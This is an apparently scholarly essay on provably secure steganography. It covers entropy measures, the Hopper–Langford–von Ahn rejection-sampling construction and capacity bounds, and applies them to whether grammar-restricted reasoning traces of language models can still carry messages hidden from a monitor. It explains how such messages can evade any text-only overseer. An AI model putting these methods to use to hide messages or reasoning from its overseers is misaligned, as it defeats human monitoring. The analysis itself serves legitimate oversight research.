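# Provably secure steganography and the entropy left in restricted output formats

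## Background: hidden messages, entropy and restricted formats

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary-looking text, picture or recording, so that an onlooker does not notice the secret communication. Provably secure steganography is the part of cryptography that defines this aim mathematically and proves which methods meet it. Much of the theory concerns entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the innocent-looking material is. The writer of a letter can hide a message by using it to choose among the many ways the letter could have come out, which is impossible if there is only one.

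Language models have become a common tool for hiding messages in text. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, count 148 methods for text and describe a shift from editing an existing text to generating a new one with a model. The same models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can force that reasoning into code, logic or another format with strict rules. Such a format permits far fewer texts than English does, and the theory can quantify how much room it leaves for a hidden message.

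### The prisoners' problem

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), date the scientific study of steganography to 1983, when Gustavus Simmons posed it as a problem about two prisoners. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a channel that the warden monitors. If he finds an encrypted or coded message, he puts both in solitary confinement. Alice therefore has to send Bob the plan in a message that doesn't make the warden suspicious.

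Alice sends texts to Bob, and an overseer, called the warden, reads them and tries to tell which ones carry a hidden message. The hidden message consists of secret bits, and a text that carries them is a stegotext. The cover distribution is the set of probabilities the overseer would assign to the possible texts if nobody hid anything. Alice and Bob usually share a secret key, and the theory assumes that the overseer knows everything else, including the hiding method.

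In Simmons's original story, the warden insists on reading every letter unencrypted, and the prisoners, who fear that he will forge letters, insist on a check value that proves who wrote each one. Simmons later summarised the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a letter has m bits of open text and r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use l of those r bits (with l smaller than r) as a hidden channel. They keep r − l bits of protection against forgery, and the open text does not change. The warden can read and understand the whole letter and still miss the hidden message, because it is in authentication bits whose exact values he could not predict.

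Encryption solves a different problem. It conceals what a message says, and anyone can see that there is a message. As Yan and colleagues point out, encrypted traffic remains identifiable, so a censor can simply block it. (Watermarking is different again: a watermark asserts ownership or origin, and it has to survive attempts to remove it.)

Computer security also has a wider notion, the covert channel, which goes back to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, define it roughly as any means by which two processes or users exchange information in violation of security policy. The channel need not look like communication. The "Light Pink Book", a US Defense Department guide to covert channels in the series known as *The Rainbow Books*, gives an example from the UNIX operating system, where nobody can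 delete a directory that still contains a file. A program with a high clearance adds a file to a directory or removes it. A program with a lower clearance then tries to delete the directory, and whether it gets an error conveys one bit. To close the channel, the designers would have to change a UNIX rule that other programs may depend on.

Cases like this led to a policy of tolerating some covert channels. Hopper and colleagues report that the Light Pink Book recommends limiting a channel's bandwidth and auditing for its use where eliminating it would cost too much. An older Defense Department text, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, had already classed channels above 100 bits per second as "high", because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and treated those below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The advice to audit is more doubtful, because an auditor may be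 unable to detect the use of a channel when both users rely on steganography to make that use look ordinary.

### How a language model writes, and what a grammar changes

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score ℓ(v) for every token v, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

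p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), with the sum over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

The surrounding program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Whoever runs the model can read off the probability of each next token and so has access to the exact cover distribution, which nobody has for a prisoner's letters. According to Yan and colleagues, most hiding methods that use language models need only these next-token probabilities from the model.

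A grammar, in the sense of computer science, is a set of rules that fixes which strings belong to a format. Grammar-constrained decoding applies those rules while the model writes. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure plainly: a parser takes the partial text and the grammar and returns the tokens that may come next, and the program prunes the model's distribution to those tokens. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) writes the result of the parser's work as a mask, a list with a 1 for each permitted token and a 0 for every other. Masking then means setting the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and rescaling the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens at some step, the new probability is

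q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w) for v in A, with the sum over the tokens w in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

Because the rescaling happens one step at a time, masking can change the relative probabilities of valid strings. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Parser Already Knows* with a grammar for binary strings of length five that accepts 00000 and all sixteen strings beginning with 1. If a model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32 without a grammar. Discarding the 15 invalid strings and rescaling would give each of the 17 valid ones probability 1/17. With masking, both digits are legal at the first step, so half of all runs begin with 0, and those runs can only produce 00000. That string therefore has probability 1/2, and the other sixteen have probability 1/32 each.

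*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that to get the 1/17 result in general, the program would have to weight each candidate token by the probability that the language model goes on to complete a valid string. Özgü and colleagues call that computation intractable and train a small model to approximate it. The language model and the grammar therefore don't fully determine the cover distribution, so the overseer also needs to know how the program draws its tokens.

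People usually want reasoning in such a format because another program has to read it. Even a minor syntax error will break a parser, a database engine or an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all be satisfied at once). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Decode-Time Grammars* that code from AI agents may reach a compiler, a database or a shell before a person has reviewed each line. In that case, it helps if a machine can check the code.

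The other motive for restricting the format is suspicion that the writer may be hiding messages. A writer explaining a step in English can phrase it in thousands of ways, and the choice of phrasing could encode a message. A format that allows only a few ways to write each step seems to leave little room to hide one.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a mask controls what the decoder can emit but does not make the finished program correct. A trace, the sequence of reasoning steps before the answer, is valid if it passes the format's grammar and checks. A valid trace can therefore still contain a mistake that the checks do not cover.

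### Three measures of unpredictability

If a trace x has probability p(x), then log2(1/p(x)) is its information content in bits. A trace with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a trace with probability 1/1024 has 10. Three summaries of these numbers matter here:

- Shannon entropy is the average information content, H = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)).
- Min-entropy is the information content of the single most likely trace. It is never larger than H.
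- The log-count is log2 of the number of valid traces, whatever their probabilities.

Shannon entropy, min-entropy and the log-count can differ widely. Suppose one trace has probability 1/2 and the remaining half is spread evenly over 2^20 other traces. Each of those has probability 2^−21 and so an information content of 21 bits. The Shannon entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11 bits. The min-entropy is 1 bit, because the most likely trace has probability 1/2. The log-count is just over 20 bits. Any single run has an information content of either 1 bit or 21 bits, and the average over many runs is 11.

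The binary strings of Özgü and colleagues show the same pattern on a smaller scale, and also show that changing the decoding procedure alone can change the entropy.

| Distribution | Log-count | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace at 1/2, 2^20 others sharing the rest | 20.0 bits | 11 bits | 1 bit |
| 17 binary strings, masking | 4.1 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 17 binary strings, all equally likely | 4.1 bits | 4.1 bits | 4.1 bits |

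The Shannon entropy can't exceed the log-count. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) states that the log-count equals the Shannon entropy plus the distance of the distribution from uniform, measured by relative entropy (defined below). In the first row of the table, that distance is about 9 bits.

Counting the permitted tokens requires only the grammar, but it can greatly overstate the entropy. Zhang and colleagues sum log2 of the number of permitted tokens over all steps, and they note that this total describes the mask, not the model's probabilities. In one of their runs, the grammar accepted any identifier at a certain position, so the mask permitted 32,451 different first tokens for the name, or about 15 bits by count. When they restricted the grammar to names the program had already declared, only those few remained. The model may have strongly preferred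 one of the 32,451 tokens, in which case the entropy at that position was much lower than 15 bits.

### What it means for a message to be undetectable

Cachin treats the overseer's task as a statistical test between two explanations of a text. Either it came from the cover distribution C, or it came from the distribution S of stegotexts. He measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy,

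D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log2(C(x)/S(x)),

which is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A hiding method is ε-secure if D(C‖S) is at most ε. It has perfect security if D(C‖S) = 0, and then no test of any kind does better than guessing without having seen the text.

When the relative entropy ε is above zero, Cachin bounds the overseer's error rates. If the overseer never accuses an innocent sender, the overseer misses a stegotext with probability at least 2^−ε, which is more than 99% for ε = 0.01. Relative entropy adds up across independent texts, so over a thousand of them it grows to 10 bits, and the guaranteed chance of escaping detection falls to about one in a thousand.

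The definition is useful only if the assumed cover distribution is realistic, as Cachin's own example shows. A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length, and the output looks exactly like random bits. This is perfectly secure steganography if the warden expects random bits, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange them.

Perfect security holds against an overseer with unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues proposed a weaker condition that is closer to how modern cryptography treats encryption, and they defined it through a game, the chosen-hiddentext attack:

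1. The overseer W may draw as many samples of ordinary communication as it likes, given any past history of the channel.
2. W gets access to a mystery device. The device is either the real encoder with a secret key, or a sampler that ignores its input and returns ordinary text of the same length.
3. W submits hidden messages of its own choice to the device and studies what comes back.
4. W outputs 1 or 0, as its guess about which device it has.

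The advantage of W is the difference that the device makes to its answers:

Adv(W) = | Pr[W outputs 1 with the encoder] − Pr[W outputs 1 with the sampler] |.

A method has computational security if this advantage is negligible for every efficient W. W is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key, and the advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length. In the 2009 version of the game by Hopper and colleagues, the overseer W can also look up the exact probability of a given history, so only the key and the identity of the device are unknown to it. A method that is secure against this overseer is also secure against a monitor who only reads the texts, provided the monitor's computing power is within the same limits.

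Capacity is the largest number of hidden bits per trace, or per token, that a sender can transmit reliably while meeting the chosen definition of security.

### A toy format

Suppose a model must solve a word problem and write its work as exactly eight arithmetic steps. Each step adds or multiplies two different numbers and stores the result under a one-letter name, for instance k = 3 + 7. The names can be any eight different letters. The two numbers can be in either order, so k = 7 + 3 is also valid. No step uses the result of another, so the steps can appear in any order. The problem has four solution routes, or ways to break it into eight such steps, and the checker accepts all of them.

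A trace in this format has no sentences to rephrase or synonyms to choose between, and a program can verify every line. But something still has to determine the letters, the order of the numbers, the sequence of the steps and the route. Cryptographers have proved that a sender can always hide a message undetectably in such choices if they are unpredictable enough. The question is whether a restricted format removes the hidden channel or only shrinks it and, if it only shrinks it, how many bits per trace are left.

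## The proof that any unpredictability allows an undetectable message

The hiding method is older than the proof that it works. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) imagined Alice using a word processor with a macro that computes one bit from each sentence she finishes. The macro uses a keyed hash function, which scrambles text into bits that nobody can predict without the key. When the bit differs from the next bit of her hidden message, which happens about every other sentence, the machine beeps and she rewrites the sentence. Bob has the same key, so he can compute the bits from the finished letter.

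Anderson and Petitcolas could not prove that a warden would miss a hidden message. If Alice hid one by swapping synonyms, such as "can" for "is able", she would have to preserve their usual frequencies, because the warden could count them. Claude Shannon had proved that a one-time pad keeps a message secret from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but steganography had no comparable theory. Part of the difficulty, they wrote, is that "we are critically dependent on our model of the covertext".

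Hopper and colleagues gave a model and a proof in 2002. In the corrected form of their method, Alice can retry each sentence only once and must send the second attempt even if the machine beeps again, a limit the proof depends on.

### Documents, histories and samples

Hopper and colleagues treat ordinary communication as a sequence of documents. A document is any unit of communication, such as an email, a network packet, an action or a pause between two words of a speech. For a language model, a document could be a token, a reasoning step or a whole trace.

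A channel is a probability distribution over sequences of documents. Equivalently, for every history h of documents already sent, the channel gives a distribution C_h over the next one. The history matters because real documents depend on earlier ones. Network packets, for example, carry sequence numbers that increase by one each time. A model that drew every packet independently from one fixed distribution would treat all orders as equally likely, but a warden would soon become suspicious if Alice sent only odd numbers.

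Alice can only sample from the channel. She supplies a history and gets back a document drawn from C_h, and she can repeat this with the same history. She doesn't know the probabilities, so she is a black-box encoder. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, justify this model with the example of photographs of city streets. Alice can presumably take them, but it's unreasonable to expect her to have an algorithm that constructs them from random numbers. Bob doesn't need to sample from the channel.

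The overseer keeps all the powers of the chosen-hiddentext game, including access to the exact probabilities. The theorem is strong because Alice knows very little about the channel and can still hide a message from an overseer who knows everything except the key.

With a language model, C_h is the distribution that the decoding program samples from, after masking if a grammar restricts the output. The program can sample from it any number of times.

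### Sending one bit

Alice and Bob share a secret key K and a counter N, which need not be secret. They also agree on a pseudorandom function F, which takes the key, the counter and a document and returns one bit. Without the key, no efficient program that sees outputs of F can tell them from a table of independent coin flips. To send the bit m, Alice does the following:

1. She draws a document d from C_h.
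2. If F_K(N, d) = m, she sends d.
3. Otherwise she draws a new document d′ from C_h and sends it, whatever bit it gives.
4. She adds one to N.

Bob computes F_K(N, s) for the document s that arrives. His answer is sometimes wrong because Alice didn't check d′. She therefore sends the same bit many times, with a new counter value each time, and Bob takes the majority of his answers.

Alice sends only unedited outputs of the ordinary sampler, so they meet whatever format restrictions the sampler enforces. If the sampler works under a grammar mask, every stegotext obeys the grammar. If a checker discards bad traces before anyone sees them, Alice draws from the traces that survive, so hers pass too. A validity check therefore can't detect her messages, and can only leave her with fewer or less likely alternatives.

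### Why the text keeps its distribution

Replace F for the moment with a truly random table f that holds an independent fair coin flip for every pair of counter value and document. Let p(d) be the probability of document d under C_h. Alice can end up sending d in two ways:

- Her first draw is d, and f gives it the wanted bit. The probability is ½ p(d).
- Her first draw gives the wrong bit, which has probability ½ whatever the document was, and her independent second draw is d. The probability is again ½ p(d).

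The total is p(d), the same as if Alice hid nothing. The table has a separate row for each counter value, so the same argument applies to every document given its history, and the whole sequence keeps the cover distribution. In Cachin's terms, the relative entropy is zero, so the method has perfect security.

The counter gives Alice a new row of the table each time, which prevents a detectable pattern in the documents she sends. Suppose instead that she uses the same row every time, and that documents a and b are equally likely. Half of all such rows give a and b different bits. If b has the bit 1 and the overseer asks Alice to hide a long run of ones, she sends b whenever her first draw is b (probability 1/2) or her first draw is a and her second is b (probability 1/4). Three quarters of the documents she sends are then b, rather than the expected half. The proof therefore does not allow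 the overseer to make a counter value repeat.

The limit of two draws is just as important. In the CRYPTO 2002 version, Hopper and colleagues let Alice keep drawing until she found a document with the right bit, up to as many times as the key has bits. Bob makes fewer errors this way, but the extra draws change how often each document is sent. With three documents of probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and a 128-bit key, the rare document is the only one with the wanted bit one time in eight. Alice then keeps drawing until she gets it or reaches the limit. Overall, she sends the rare document about 13% of the time instead of 2%.

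Dedić and colleagues report that the analysis in the conference version was flawed and that the full version contains a different construction. The 2009 journal version credits Lea Kissner, Tal Malkin and Omer Reingold with finding the error. It also explains that extra draws can produce the same document twice, in which case the function returns the same bit twice, so the two tests aren't independent. For longer searches, the journal version avoids this by counting how often each document has come up and feeding the count into the function, which gives every test an independent, even chance of success.

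### From a random table to a short key

Alice and Bob can't share a table with an entry for every possible document, so in practice they use F and a short key. Hopper and colleagues show that this reveals nothing unless the overseer can break F.

Suppose some overseer W can tell the encoder from the ordinary channel with an advantage of 10%. Anyone could then use W to attack F, that is, to tell whether a mystery function is F with an unknown key or a random table. The attacker runs W, and whenever W requests the encoding of a message, the attacker carries out Alice's steps with the mystery function in place of F_K. If the mystery function is F_K, W receives the real encoder's output. If it is a random table, W receives exactly the cover distribution, by the argument above. The attacker gives W's guess as its own, so it also has an advantage of 10%.

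The attack takes little more computation than running W. If W makes q queries for encodings of one bit each, with n repetitions per bit, the attack adds at most 2qn evaluations of the mystery function and the time needed for q encodings. The advantage of every efficient overseer is therefore at most that of some efficient attack on F, which is negligible if F is pseudorandom.

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. However, Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) dispute that secure steganography requires one-way functions.

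With a longer key, Alice can also hide a message from an overseer with unlimited computing power. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) keeps the two draws but replaces F with a family of functions that look random only on a limited number of inputs. Hiding n bits requires a key whose length grows in proportion to n plus the logarithm of the number of possible documents. The paper calls the scheme the natural analogue of a one-time pad, and each key is likewise good for only one message. For longer messages, the paper stretches a short key with a pseudorandom generator, so security again depends on the overseer having limited computing power.

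### How often Bob reads the bit correctly

Bob's chance of getting the right bit from one document is easy to calculate, again with f as a random table. With probability 1/2, the first draw has the wanted bit. If it doesn't, the second draw can rescue the situation only if it is a different document, because the same document would give the same wrong bit. A different document has the wanted bit half the time. So

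Pr[correct] = 1/2 + (1/4) Pr[the two draws differ].

The probability that two draws produce the same document is Σ p(d)², which can't exceed the probability of the most likely document, 2^−δ in a channel with min-entropy δ. Kiayias and colleagues state that Bob therefore reads the bit correctly with probability at least 1/2 + (1/4)(1 − 2^−δ), which is above 1/2 for any positive δ.

Suppose each copy of the bit is received correctly with probability 1/2 + g. If Alice repeats the bit n times, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2g²n). Repeating it n = 5/(2g²) times keeps this probability to at most e^−5, or about 0.7%.

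In the toy format, consider a single step where only the order of the two numbers can vary. If the model writes k = 3 + 7 and k = 7 + 3 equally often, two draws differ half the time. Bob is right with probability 0.625, so g = 0.125 and n = 160. If the model instead writes k = 3 + 7 99% of the time, two draws differ with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. Bob is then right with probability 0.50495, so g = 0.00495 and n is about 102,000.

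| Distribution of one document | Chance that two draws differ | Bob correct, per document | Documents for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two documents, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.625 | 160 |
| Two documents, 99:1 | 0.0198 | 0.505 | 102,000 |
| One at 1/2, 2^20 others sharing the rest | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 72 |
| Very many documents, each very rare | almost 1 | 0.75 | 40 |

The 99:1 channel is slow but still works, because Alice can repeat the bit as many times as she needs without changing the cover distribution. A format designer who reduces a free choice to a 99:1 preference therefore makes this method more than 600 times slower but no easier to detect. To close the channel at that step, the designer has to give the alternative probability zero.

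The last two rows show that this construction makes poor use of high entropy. Bob misreads each document at least a quarter of the time, however unpredictable the documents are. The distribution with one trace at 1/2 has a Shannon entropy of 11 bits per document, yet the method needs 72 documents to hide one bit. The method wastes a lot of entropy even in the 99:1 case, where each document has a Shannon entropy of about 0.081 bits and 102,000 of them contain more than 8,000 bits.

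The bound is also cautious. A normal approximation puts the number of repetitions for the same error at about 90 in the equal case and about 62,000 in the 99:1 case. For a long message, Alice can save more with an error-correcting code, which spreads the redundancy over many bits at once. If e is the error rate per document, Shannon's coding theorem sets the minimum at 1/(1 − H2(e)) documents per hidden bit, where H2(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. That comes to about 22 documents in the equal case and about 14,000 in the 99:1 case. With the best possible error rate of 1/4, Dedić and colleagues put the factor at about 5. (The full 2002 version by Hopper and colleagues estimates that a code of twice the message length will do for an error rate of 3/8, which is far below Shannon's minimum.)

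A simpler improvement for very predictable channels is to treat several documents as one. Dedić and colleagues note that a group of n documents has at least n times the min-entropy of a single document, and that grouping works better than error correction when the entropy is extremely low. In the 99:1 case, two groups of 100 steps differ with probability 0.86, and Bob reads a group correctly with probability 0.716. Alice then needs 54 groups, or 5,400 steps instead of 102,000. However, she has to draw all 100 steps in a group before sending any of them, and may have to draw all 100 again.

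### Entropy has to keep arriving

Repetition helps only if each new document brings some unpredictability, so Hopper and colleagues add a condition they call informativeness. A channel is (L, α, β)-informative if, after every possible history of at most L documents, the next β documents together have a min-entropy of at least α bits. A channel is "always informative" if this holds for every L. Informally, at least one in every β documents must have a probable alternative.

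The condition allows long stretches in which the next document is certain, which suits grammars because they often force a bracket, a comma or an equals sign. For an always informative channel, Bob's average chance of reading a document correctly is at least 1/2 + (1 − 2^(−α/β))/(4β), so enough repetitions make the error as small as Alice likes. But forced documents increase the number of repetitions needed, because Bob reads each of them correctly only half the time. Suppose that one token in ten is a choice between two equally likely options and the grammar forces the other nine. Bob's average excess over 1/2 falls from 0.125 to 0.0125, and one bit takes 16,000 tokens. If Alice treats each run of ten tokens as one document, she again needs only 160 documents, or 1,600 tokens.

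If the condition fails, the unpredictability runs out. For example, in a format whose first step determines all the later ones, C_h gives one document probability 1 after that step. The two draws then always coincide, so Bob can only guess the hidden bit, however many times it is repeated. Hopper and colleagues note that their theorems extend to channels that are informative only up to some length L, with a limit on the total number of hidden bits that depends on L, α and β.

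A single trace is such a channel, since it ends. Suppose the toy format fixes everything except the order of the two numbers in each of the eight steps, and both orders are equally likely. The trace then has 8 bits of entropy. If Alice hides the same bit in all eight steps, Bob's majority vote is right about 76% of the time. If she treats the whole trace as one document, he is right about 75% of the time. Neither approach sends even one bit reliably. This is a limit of the method, though, because a sender who knows the probabilities could encode eight encrypted bits as the eight choices of order.

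With a 99:1 preference in every step, the whole trace has only about 0.65 bits of Shannon entropy. A fair bit that Bob can always recover from the trace and the key requires at least 1 bit of entropy in the trace, so no method can embed such a bit and keep the distribution intact.

This limit applies to one trace. If the model solves more problems in the same format, each new trace adds choices, and the channel may be always informative over the series even though every trace is short. If the orders are equally likely, twenty traces contain the 160 steps that Alice needs. Bob has to receive all twenty traces and know which order they came in.

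### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a sampler that lets Alice return to the same history and draw again, independently of the first draw. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of all their constructions and warn, "Our security proofs only hold under the assumption that the channel oracle is perfect." The channel oracle is their term for the sampler. The assumption is doubtful when the sampler is a person, so the proof doesn't cover Alice at her word processor. Someone who has just written a sentence and has to write another in its place will probably avoid or vary the first one, and a warden could exploit that.

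An enemy may also be able to detect steganography by timing analysis, as Hopper and colleagues note in the 2002 version, where they attach a time to every bit on the channel. If a second draw makes a document late, Alice has to make sure it is sent at the time given by the channel distribution.

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, asked what happens when Alice's sampler is imperfect. They point out that this kind of proof shows that the stegotext matches the distribution Alice samples, which may not be the one the overseer expects. Hidden correlations between documents have broken many practical systems. People long hid messages in the least significant bits of a picture's pixels because those bits looked random, but in 2001 Moskowitz, Longdon and Chang found that they correlate strongly with the most significant bits.

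Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich studied samplers that use only the last few documents of the history. For the public-key method they analysed, such a sampler is safe exactly when no efficient test can distinguish the true channel from one with the same short memory. They also constructed an artificial high-entropy channel where an efficient overseer almost always detects the method if the sampler's memory is one document too short, provided that a standard problem in number theory (the discrete logarithm) is hard. They were able to weaken the sampling assumption, but wrote that the entropy assumption "appears inherent to the problem".

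They also wrote in 2006 that they knew of no naturally occurring source that anyone could sample given an arbitrary history. Their example is a picture of a teddy bear, where the sampler would have to look at the ears and produce many noses to match. Randomised programs could be sampled this way, but a prisoner who sent their output would attract suspicion. Language models have changed this, because a program can repeatedly rerun a model on the same text with new random numbers, and people now expect to see text from models. Pang (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, tested a sampling-based method on three large language models and reports efficiency and capacity comparable to those of existing provably secure methods.

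Alice must still sample from exactly the distribution the overseer expects. If she leaves out part of the prompt or uses a different mask, the proof guarantees only that her text looks like the output of that altered process.

The remaining assumptions are easier to meet or to relax:

- **A shared key.** Von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, give protocols for two parties who have never met or exchanged a secret. These work only against an overseer with limited computing power.
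- **A synchronised counter.** Hopper and colleagues show how to do without one. Alice starts with a number of ordinary documents that hide nothing, and both sides compute a starting value from them with a second key. The documents need enough entropy that the value is unlikely to repeat.
- **A known history.** The model gives both Alice and Bob the record of what she has sent so far. Alice needs it to draw from the right distribution.
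- **A channel that doesn't help to break F.** If samples from the channel made it easier to attack the pseudorandom function, the reduction would fail. Hopper and colleagues consider this of little practical concern, because the existence of such a channel would already have shown that the function was insecure.
- **An overseer who only reads.** The theorem doesn't cover an overseer who alters the texts on the way.

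### From the theorem to a real model

The theorem implies that if at least two reasoning traces have positive probability under the expected distribution, no efficient test of the texts can assure a monitor that nobody is using the choice between them to send a message, unless the test also breaks the pseudorandom function. A better classifier or more samples would not help, and the result holds for formal languages as well as for English.

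The theorem applies only to an overseer who sees nothing but the texts. Someone who can inspect the decoding program, its random numbers or the sender's files may well find the key.

The theorem also doesn't specify who the sender is. In the construction, a program draws samples, evaluates F and decides which sample to send. Whoever controls the decoding program can do this with an unmodified language model and grammar, using the model as the sampler. To send a message by itself, a model would need a key, a way to compute a function like F while it writes, and influence over which of its possible outputs is sent. The proof is not evidence that any existing model has these things.

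Proving that a channel is possible doesn't establish how fast it is. Suppose the toy format has a 99:1 preference for one order in each of its eight steps and no other freedom. If Alice treats each trace as one document, Bob reads it correctly with probability 0.537, and sending a single hidden bit takes about 1,830 traces.

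## Proofs of how much can be hidden, and by whom

The 1,830 traces in the last example together have nearly 1,200 bits of Shannon entropy, and Alice hides one bit in them. No method can hide more bits than the traces have entropy, but a better method than Alice's can come much closer to that limit. How close depends on whether she knows the exact probabilities of the cover distribution, has an estimate of them, or has only samples.

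### The entropy bound

Let M be the hidden message, K the key and S the stegotext. H(X | Y) is the entropy that X still has, on average, for someone who knows Y. The mutual information I(M; S | K) = H(M | K) − H(M | S, K) is the amount by which seeing S reduces a key holder's uncertainty about M. The bound follows from three conditions:

- Alice and Bob choose the key without regard to the message, so H(M | K) = H(M).
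- Bob can always recover the message from the stegotext and the key, so H(M | S, K) = 0.
- The method has perfect security, so S has the cover distribution C, and H(S) = H(C).

With the key independent of the message and Bob never in error, H(M) = I(M; S | K). Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S | K) − H(S | M, K). The subtracted term can't be negative, and knowing the key can't raise the entropy of S. Therefore

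H(M) = I(M; S | K) ≤ H(S | K) ≤ H(S) = H(C).

A random message of λ bits has λ bits of entropy, so a trace with 8 bits of entropy can carry at most 8 hidden bits. The term H(S | M, K) measures the entropy wasted on choices in the trace that the encoder makes at random instead of basing them on the message. If Bob may fail to decode the message with probability e, Fano's inequality loosens the limit to (H(C) + 1)/(1 − e).

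Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, calls it well established that the most a perfectly secure method can hide is the entropy of the cover source. For most sources, this maximum grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Perfect security also requires at least one key bit per hidden bit. If the stegotext has the cover distribution whatever the message M is, the stegotext alone reveals nothing about M. All the uncertainty about M then has to come from the key K, so H(M) ≤ H(K). Computational security removes this limit, because a pseudorandom generator can stretch a short key.

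The entropy bound still holds for a language model when stegotexts only have to pass efficient tests, because the overseer can compute the probability C(x) that the model produces any text x. The overseer can then average the information content log2(1/C(x)) over many texts. For ordinary texts this average approaches their entropy, H(C). The average for stegotexts must be almost exactly the same, or the overseer could efficiently detect the difference. By Gibbs' inequality, the entropy of the stegotexts is at most their average, so the hidden message can't exceed H(C) by more than a negligible amount.

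For a model that writes token by token, the entropy of a trace is the sum of the entropies at each step:

H(C) = Σ E[H(q_t)],

where q_t is the distribution of token t after masking, and E averages over the tokens that came before it. Suppose the model writes k = 3 + 7 as six tokens, including the line break, and only the order of the numbers is free. If both orders are equally likely, the first number contributes 1 bit. The second number contributes nothing, because the first determines it, and neither do the other four tokens. The average is 1/6 bit per token.

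The calculation has to use the distribution the program actually samples from. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the program divides the model's scores by a temperature before applying the softmax. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. If the model prefers one of two tokens by 9 to 1, halving the temperature makes the preference 81 to 1, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.47 to 0.095 bits. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always picks the top token, and Alice can't hide any information from an overseer who expects this.

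### Fixed-length messages and min-entropy

Shannon entropy limits the average number of bits a sender can hide per trace. Alice can reach this limit in the example of binary strings with masking, where 00000 has probability 1/2 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1 have probability 1/32 each. She first encrypts her message, so its bits look like coin flips. If the next bit is 0, she sends 00000, which carries one hidden bit. If it is 1, she sends a 1 followed by the next four bits of her message, which carries five hidden bits. Each string appears with exactly the probability given above, and she hides ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3 bits on average, which equals the Shannon entropy.

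However, Alice can't guarantee two bits in any particular string. Suppose she must hide exactly λ random bits in each trace, and Bob must always recover them. For a given key, the most likely trace can stand for only one of the 2^λ messages, so she sends it with probability at most 2^−λ. Its probability in the cover distribution is 2^−δ, where δ is the min-entropy. These probabilities must be equal for her traces to match the cover distribution, so λ can be at most δ. For the binary strings with masking, this limit is 1 bit.

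Hopper and colleagues turned this argument into an explicit attack on encoders that hide a fixed number of bits in each block of documents. The overseer draws ordinary blocks, notes which one is most common, and requests many encodings of every possible message. If the encoder hides more bits than the min-entropy, that block turns up too rarely for at least one message. The attack is efficient only for small blocks. With 10 bits of min-entropy, the overseer can request up to about two billion encodings under their theorem.

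Min-entropy is therefore the right measure for a fixed-length message that must arrive in one block without error. Shannon entropy is right for a long stream, where the number of hidden bits can vary from trace to trace. For 100 traces from the distribution with one trace at probability 1/2 and 2^20 others sharing the rest, the min-entropy guarantees room for only 100 bits. The Shannon entropy is 1,100 bits, and the traces have room for at least 900 with a probability of about 98%. Half of these traces can carry 21 hidden bits each, which matters to a monitor worried about a single short secret.

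### What it costs not to know the probabilities

Alice knows the probabilities in the binary-string example, but a black-box encoder has to work from samples. The number of samples it needs grows quickly with the number of hidden bits.

Hopper and colleagues extended their one-bit method to blocks. Alice and Bob use a keyed function that returns λ bits instead of one, and Alice draws blocks until the function returns her message, which takes about 2^λ draws. If a block has min-entropy δ, Bob's error rate is at most e^−λ + λ2^(λ−δ), plus a negligible term for the pseudorandom function. Hiding 10 bits in a block with 20 bits of min-entropy takes about 1,000 draws, and Bob errs at most 1% of the time. The message then uses half the block's min-entropy, a far larger share than in the one-bit method.

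Hopper and colleagues also proved that no encoder of this kind can do much better on every channel. For any encoder that draws at most t samples per block, they construct a channel that defeats it:

1. Each document is a pair (x, p(x)), where x is a random number of k bits and p is a secret polynomial. Any t + 1 points determine p, but t points do not.
2. The encoder sees at most t pairs. If it makes up a new pair, its guess for p(x) is right with probability at most 2^−k.
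3. The overseer draws t + 1 pairs, computes p and can then recognise a false pair.
4. The encoder therefore has to send one of the pairs it drew. Bob's decoding rule divides all documents into 2^λ groups, one for each message, and t samples fall into at most t of them.

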